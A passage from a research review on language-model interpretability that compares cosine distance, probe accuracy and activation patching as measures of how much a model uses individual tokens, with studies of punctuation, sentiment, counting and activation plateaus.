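They also trained classifiers on the average vector of each word class in the encoders. The classifiers did better at layers where the vectors varied in fewer independent ways, especially for determiners, pronouns and prepositions. But this compares layers, so it doesn't show which tokens in a sentence are most informative. The study also left out punctuation.

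We would expect distance and recoverability to differ most for punctuation. Full stops that are attention sinks can have a cosine distance close to zero in the middle layers, but Razzhigaev and colleagues found that punctuation tokens were among the best for reconstructing the text. A full stop could therefore rank near the bottom by uncorrected cosine distance and near the top by reconstruction.

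Klafka and Ettinger's sentences would be a good basis for a direct test in BERT. Researchers could change the number or gender of either noun, or the tense of the verb, and measure the standardised cosine distance at each of the other four words. These five changes would give 20 distances per layer to compare with the accuracy of probes trained on the same words. The earlier layers would probably be the most useful, because probes are nearly perfect at the last layer and their accuracies differ too little to rank.

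The test should also average the change vectors and record the length of the average, because a token's representation can rotate by a large angle in a different direction each time and contain nothing a probe can recover. If these lengths correlated with probe accuracy much better than cosine distances did, inconsistent rotation would be a practical problem in BERT and not only a theoretical one.

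## Does the model use the information at the tokens that change?

The size of a change in a token's vector does not determine how much the model uses it. The clearest evidence comes from stories in which a decoder has to keep track of who likes parties. Adding irrelevant text to these stories roughly quadrupled the importance of full stops relative to the phrases before them, even though text added after a token cannot change that token's cosine distance. We found no study that ranks the tokens of a sentence by both cosine distance and effect on the output.

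### Why a large change can have no effect

Suppose a decoder has to continue "The lawyer who questioned the judge" with "was" or "were". Changing "lawyer" to "lawyers" changes the vector for "questioned", but this affects the choice of verb only if a later attention step uses the change. No attention steps follow the last layer, so the last-layer vector for "questioned" can affect only the prediction of the word right after it. It can't affect the choice between "was" and "were", however large the cosine distance between its singular and plural versions.

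In earlier layers, attention may give "questioned" little weight, or use only directions in which the token's vector has not changed. Later layers may also remove a small change.

Activation patching tests whether the change matters, in this case by copying one token's vector, at one layer, from the plural run into the singular run. As *PatchLens* points out, researchers usually sweep over many layers and positions. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count letters, patches every token at every layer and computes the share of the original behaviour that each patch restores:

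share restored = (M_patched − M_singular) / (M_plural − M_singular)

M is some measure of the output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, often prefers the difference between two tokens' logits (their scores before softmax) to the probability of one token. If the logit of "were" minus the logit of "was" is −2 for the singular sentence, 3 for the plural and −1 after the patch, the patch restored 1/5 of the difference between the two sentences.

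### Comparing the two rankings

To compare distance with use, a researcher could measure every token's cosine distance at one layer, patch each token in turn at that layer, and compute the rank correlation between the two lists. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Token | Cosine distance | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 |
| lawyer(s) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| who | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| questioned | 0.05 | 0.10 |
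| the | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| judge | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The rank correlation is 0.60 over all six tokens but only 0.30 without the first token, "The". The causal mask guarantees that "The" has a zero in both columns, so the calculation should exclude tokens before the edit.

Some correlation is also inevitable, because replacing a vector with a nearly identical one can't have much effect. A useful control is to rotate each token's vector by the same angle as the real patch but in a different direction. If this has as much effect as the real patch, the effect reflects the size of the change and not the information in it.

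The studies we found compare layers, not tokens. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how much the instructions placed before a user's message change each layer of 17 models. They used CKA, which measures how similarly two sets of vectors are arranged. In 16 models, patching the five most changed layers altered the answers to coding questions more than patching the five least changed. This is some evidence that models make more use of the layers that change more, but the built-in correlation could explain part of the result.

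*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) compares clean text with corrupted text. For each layer, it measures the cosine distance between the two texts' average token vectors and the share of corruption-induced errors that patching corrects. The two measures do not track each other across layers. But averaging over tokens can hide a change at the token that matters. In *Vernier* (2026), a training method changed the last token's cosine similarity between two versions of a prompt by 0.032 at the final layer of Qwen-7B, while the average over all positions changed by only 0.006.

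Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the vectors of the same word in two sentences, such as "cloud" in "The dark cloud" and "The data cloud". In Qwen2.5-32B, the median cosine distance between the two vectors of a word with unrelated meanings rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle layers, then fell to 0.42 in the late layers. When they swapped the two vectors, the share of the ten most likely next tokens that matched the other sentence's kept rising, from 0.23 in the early layers to 0.66 in the middle layers and 0.95 in the late layers.

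Scott and colleagues conclude that cosine distance misses distinctions that the late layers use. We think much of the growth in the patching effect comes from the set-up. A swap in the last layer can change only the prediction at the swapped word, and the swapped vector fully determines that prediction. The match measured at that word therefore has to approach 100%, whatever the cosine distance. The result shows that two fairly similar vectors can give very different predictions, but it doesn't show how much the word influences later tokens.

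Patching at the ambiguous word also can't work for one of their example pairs, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The sentences differ only after "bank", so a decoder's vectors for that word are identical in both.

### Sentiment at commas and full stops

Punctuation is a good test because it has little meaning of its own. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave Pythia-2.8B short stories about two people, one who likes parties and one who hates them. Each story ends with an invitation to a gala and the start of a sentence about one of the two, such as "John feels very". They measured the difference between the logits of "excited" and "nervous".

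They then replaced the value vectors at the commas with ones from a story with the opposite preferences. They kept the attention weights fixed, because otherwise the model could have attended to other tokens instead.

| Value vectors replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Phrases including their commas | −75% |
| Phrases without their commas | −38% |
| Commas only | −37% |

The commas matter about as much as all the words before them. A comma is neither positive nor negative by itself, so the sentiment information it supplies must have come from those words in earlier layers.

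Tigges and colleagues also added irrelevant text after each phrase, such as a sentence about the person's red hat. They divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases before them:

| Irrelevant tokens added | Full-stop effect ÷ phrase effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

The ratio doesn't show whether the full stops gained influence or the phrases lost it. Either way, cosine distance could not have predicted the rise. In a decoder, text added after "John loves parties." can't change the vectors for any of those tokens, so their cosine distances are exactly the same with 22 extra tokens as with none. No other measure based only on those vectors could predict it either, because how much the model uses a token also depends on what later tokens look for. (This argument is exact only for the first person in the story, since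 the second person's phrase comes after the first piece of irrelevant text.)

The researchers found a similar pattern in real film reviews. They chose reviews that contained commas and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, then removed the one direction that best captured sentiment from the model's vectors. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62% when they removed it at every token, and to 82% when they removed it only at commas. Replacing each comma's whole vector with the average comma vector lowered accuracy to 81%.

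Nearly all of the comma's contribution to this task therefore seems to lie along one direction. An edit that changed the comma's vector along a different direction could produce a large cosine distance without affecting the classification. The result also fits Razzhigaev and colleagues' finding that punctuation tokens are among the best for reconstructing earlier text, and is evidence that the model uses some of the information in those tokens.

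### Do other decoders rely on punctuation?

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, found large differences between models. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" to questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?"

One test zeroed the vectors for all full stops and question marks, one layer at a time. Punctuation counted as necessary at a layer if accuracy collapsed. A second test zeroed the vectors for all the remaining tokens instead, and punctuation counted as sufficient if accuracy stayed high.

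| Model | Layers where punctuation is sufficient | Layers where it is both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | includes 7 to 11 | five of twelve |
| DeepSeek | first and last | first |
| Gemma | 12, 15 and 17 | none |

In GPT-2, the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in the last five layers. The example prompt ends with a question mark, and if GPT-2 produces its answer at that token, the architecture guarantees this result in the last layer. The result would then show where the model produces its answer, without showing that it uses punctuation to store the text.

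Strangely, at layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when the researchers zeroed every token except the question mark, but low when they zeroed only the full stops. Accuracy fell gradually as they restored more of the other tokens while keeping the full stops at zero. They suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark.

We think attention sinks could explain this. If full stops normally absorb a lot of attention, zeroing them could shift that attention to ordinary words, whose value vectors would then outweigh the useful information. Full stops would then be necessary even if they stored no information about the text.

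A better test replaces the vector at the first full stop with one from another text, then asks the model about that other text. For example, the model reads "Dave is nice." with the full stop's vector from "Ben is purple." and is asked whether Ben is purple. In GPT-2, this worked best at layer 4. In DeepSeek, the rate of expected answers jumped from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4, then fell back to 20%. In Gemma, the replacement had almost no effect. Swapping the words of the first sentence but not the full stop worked in GPT-2's early layers and had largely stopped working by layer 4. This suggests that some of the sentence's information had moved to the full stop by then.

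Chauhan and colleagues also tested whether the model summarises subjects and adjectives early or keeps using them in later layers. In GPT-2, swapping either worked much better in early layers than in later ones. Swapping the outcome of an "if" rule showed the same pattern, with the success rate falling from about 50% at the first layer to 5% by layer 6. Later layers seem to rely on copies of the information at other tokens.

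Cosine distance would probably make it look as if the model still uses the information at a replaced adjective in the late layers, when it has mostly stopped doing so. David and colleagues found that the angle at a mistyped token did not consistently decline with depth. If a replaced adjective behaves the same way, its distance will still be large in those layers.

For rules about "all" things, the success rate stayed at about 40% or higher in every layer of every model. The researchers infer that the models never stop processing the predicate, such as "nice" in "All blue things are nice". But at the last layer, a swap at that token can't affect an answer that comes later. The 40% there must come from questions where the model would have given the expected answer without the swap, which is plausible with only three possible answers. Subtracting the success rate without a swap would show whether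 the swap has any effect.

### Counting objects in images

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with probes in a vision transformer, which divides an image into square tiles and treats each as a token. They trained the model to count up to ten black shapes, with the answer coming from a classification token like BERT's.

One experiment used two images, one with objects A and B and the other with only A. The tile showing A looks the same in both, so its vector can differ only because of the rest of the image. Copying this vector from the two-object run into the one-object run in the middle layers changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. The model was therefore using a context-dependent change at a token whose tile was the same in both images.

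Probe accuracy did not match the effects of patching. Probes were weakly accurate at reading the count from object tiles in the middle layers, but over 90% accurate in the final layers, where patching those tiles had no effect. Probes on the classification token's vector were also accurate from the middle layers on, but patching that vector changed the answer only in the final layers.

Part of this mismatch arises because the probes had to choose between ten counts, while the patch only had to change the model's answer from 1 to 2. In another example, Huang and Chang patched a single rectangle's vector from a four-object image into an image of the rectangle alone. The answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 4. The vector may therefore have held a rough signal that there were more objects, which would be enough to change the answer but not to identify the exact count.

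The study covers one model and simple artificial images, but *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar gap in transformers trained on bracket sequences. Probes could decode a geometry of distances that the transformers did not use to make their predictions.

### How far can a vector turn without changing the output?

Even when the model uses a token, that token's vector can rotate a long way with little effect on the output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated the last token's vector in an early layer of GPT-2 towards random directions, keeping its length constant. The predicted probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached 40 degrees (a cosine distance of 0.23). This flat range did not appear when they started from an artificial random vector instead of a real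 one.

However, a real edit doesn't rotate a vector in a random direction. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 reacted sooner to a rotation towards another real vector than to one in a random direction. In a later note in their report, they were less confident in this result because it may depend on how they chose the random directions.

A similar problem arose with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a vector as a sum of a few learned directions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes earlier work in which replacing a vector with such an approximation changed the model's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that the effect no longer looked abnormally large with better-chosen random directions. The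 control we suggested above would need equally careful choices.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in small steps from one prompt's vector to another's, rather than in random directions. They used 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in the Qwen2 and OLMo models. The output typically changed little at first, jumped near the middle, then levelled off again. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, and nearly absent in untrained models. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

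For prompts with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output of the smallest Qwen2 model changed more evenly. A small rotation can therefore have almost no effect or a roughly proportional one, depending on the vector's starting position and the direction in which it is rotated.

*Activation plateaus*, a 2025 fellowship project on GPT-2 Large, traced the flat ranges to the feed-forward networks. Holding those networks' outputs constant removed the flat ranges, while holding attention's outputs constant left them mostly intact. The ranges also became flatter with each additional layer after the change. The same rotation could therefore matter more late in the model than early, as long as a later step still uses the token.

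Models are also much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated vectors at layer 2 in six recent models. They mainly measured how far this moved the vector at the second-to-last layer, but they also measured the change in the predicted probabilities, which differed by a factor of up to about 70 between the least and most sensitive directions. Changes at two tokens with the same cosine distance could therefore have very different effects on the output.

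They also found that the models were more sensitive to meaningful directions, such as the average difference between "He ran home" and "She ran home", than to mixtures of two such directions. Using their typical fitted value, we calculate that a representation has to turn only about 5% further toward an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions than toward either one alone to have the same effect. This gap is much smaller than the differences between individual directions, so it matters far less for interpreting cosine distances.

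### What patching can miss

Patching can miss a token that the model uses if another token carries the same information. Suppose a model predicts "were" whenever either "who" or "judge" indicates a plural subject. Copying the plural vector for "who" into the singular run changes the prediction to "were", but copying the singular vector for "who" into the plural run changes nothing, because "judge" still indicates a plural. The first test alone would suggest that "who" determines the prediction, and the second that the model ignores it. Patching in both directions, and patching the two tokens together, would reveal that either token is enough to produce "were".

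*Refit the Probe* (2026) found this kind of redundancy within a single vector in Mamba, a non-transformer language model. Copying the whole vector from a clean run nearly restored the right answer, but removing up to 32 directions from it didn't break the model's performance. Tigges and colleagues also mention that models can compensate for damaged parts, which may be why their interventions don't account for all of the model's performance.

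Tokens can also matter as a group even if each one scores low when patched alone, because the information may be spread over several of them. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) patched one position at a time in a transformer for data tables. One of the 265 positions restored the whole effect when the model processed a single test example, but no position restored much when it processed 64 examples together.

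Patches also create combinations that never occur in normal use. A plural vector for "who" next to a singular vector for "lawyer" may disrupt the model's processing, and a zero vector is even more unusual. Tigges and colleagues fixed the attention weights, which prevents the model from attending less to the patched token, but the weights then no longer match the vectors. Their result shows how much sentiment information passes through commas under the original attention pattern, not how the model would behave if its attention could adjust to the patch.

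Finally, the result depends on the output measure. When the researchers removed the sentiment direction at every token in the film reviews, Pythia's accuracy fell by 38 percentage points. Commas accounted for 18 of those points, or nearly half. But removing the direction at commas reduced the logit difference by 18%, about a quarter of the 71% reduction from removing it at every token.

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) has a more extreme example, from experiments on how a model represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. Patching at layer 32 changed about a third of the model's five most likely next tokens, but the KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, was only about 10⁻⁸. By a standard inequality, the probability of any set of tokens can then change by at most √(10⁻⁸/2), or about 0.00007. Both results are possible if the model is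 almost certain of its first choice and the patch only reorders very unlikely alternatives. A researcher who ranked tokens by changes in the top five could conclude that the model relies on a token even though patching it has practically no effect on what the model writes.
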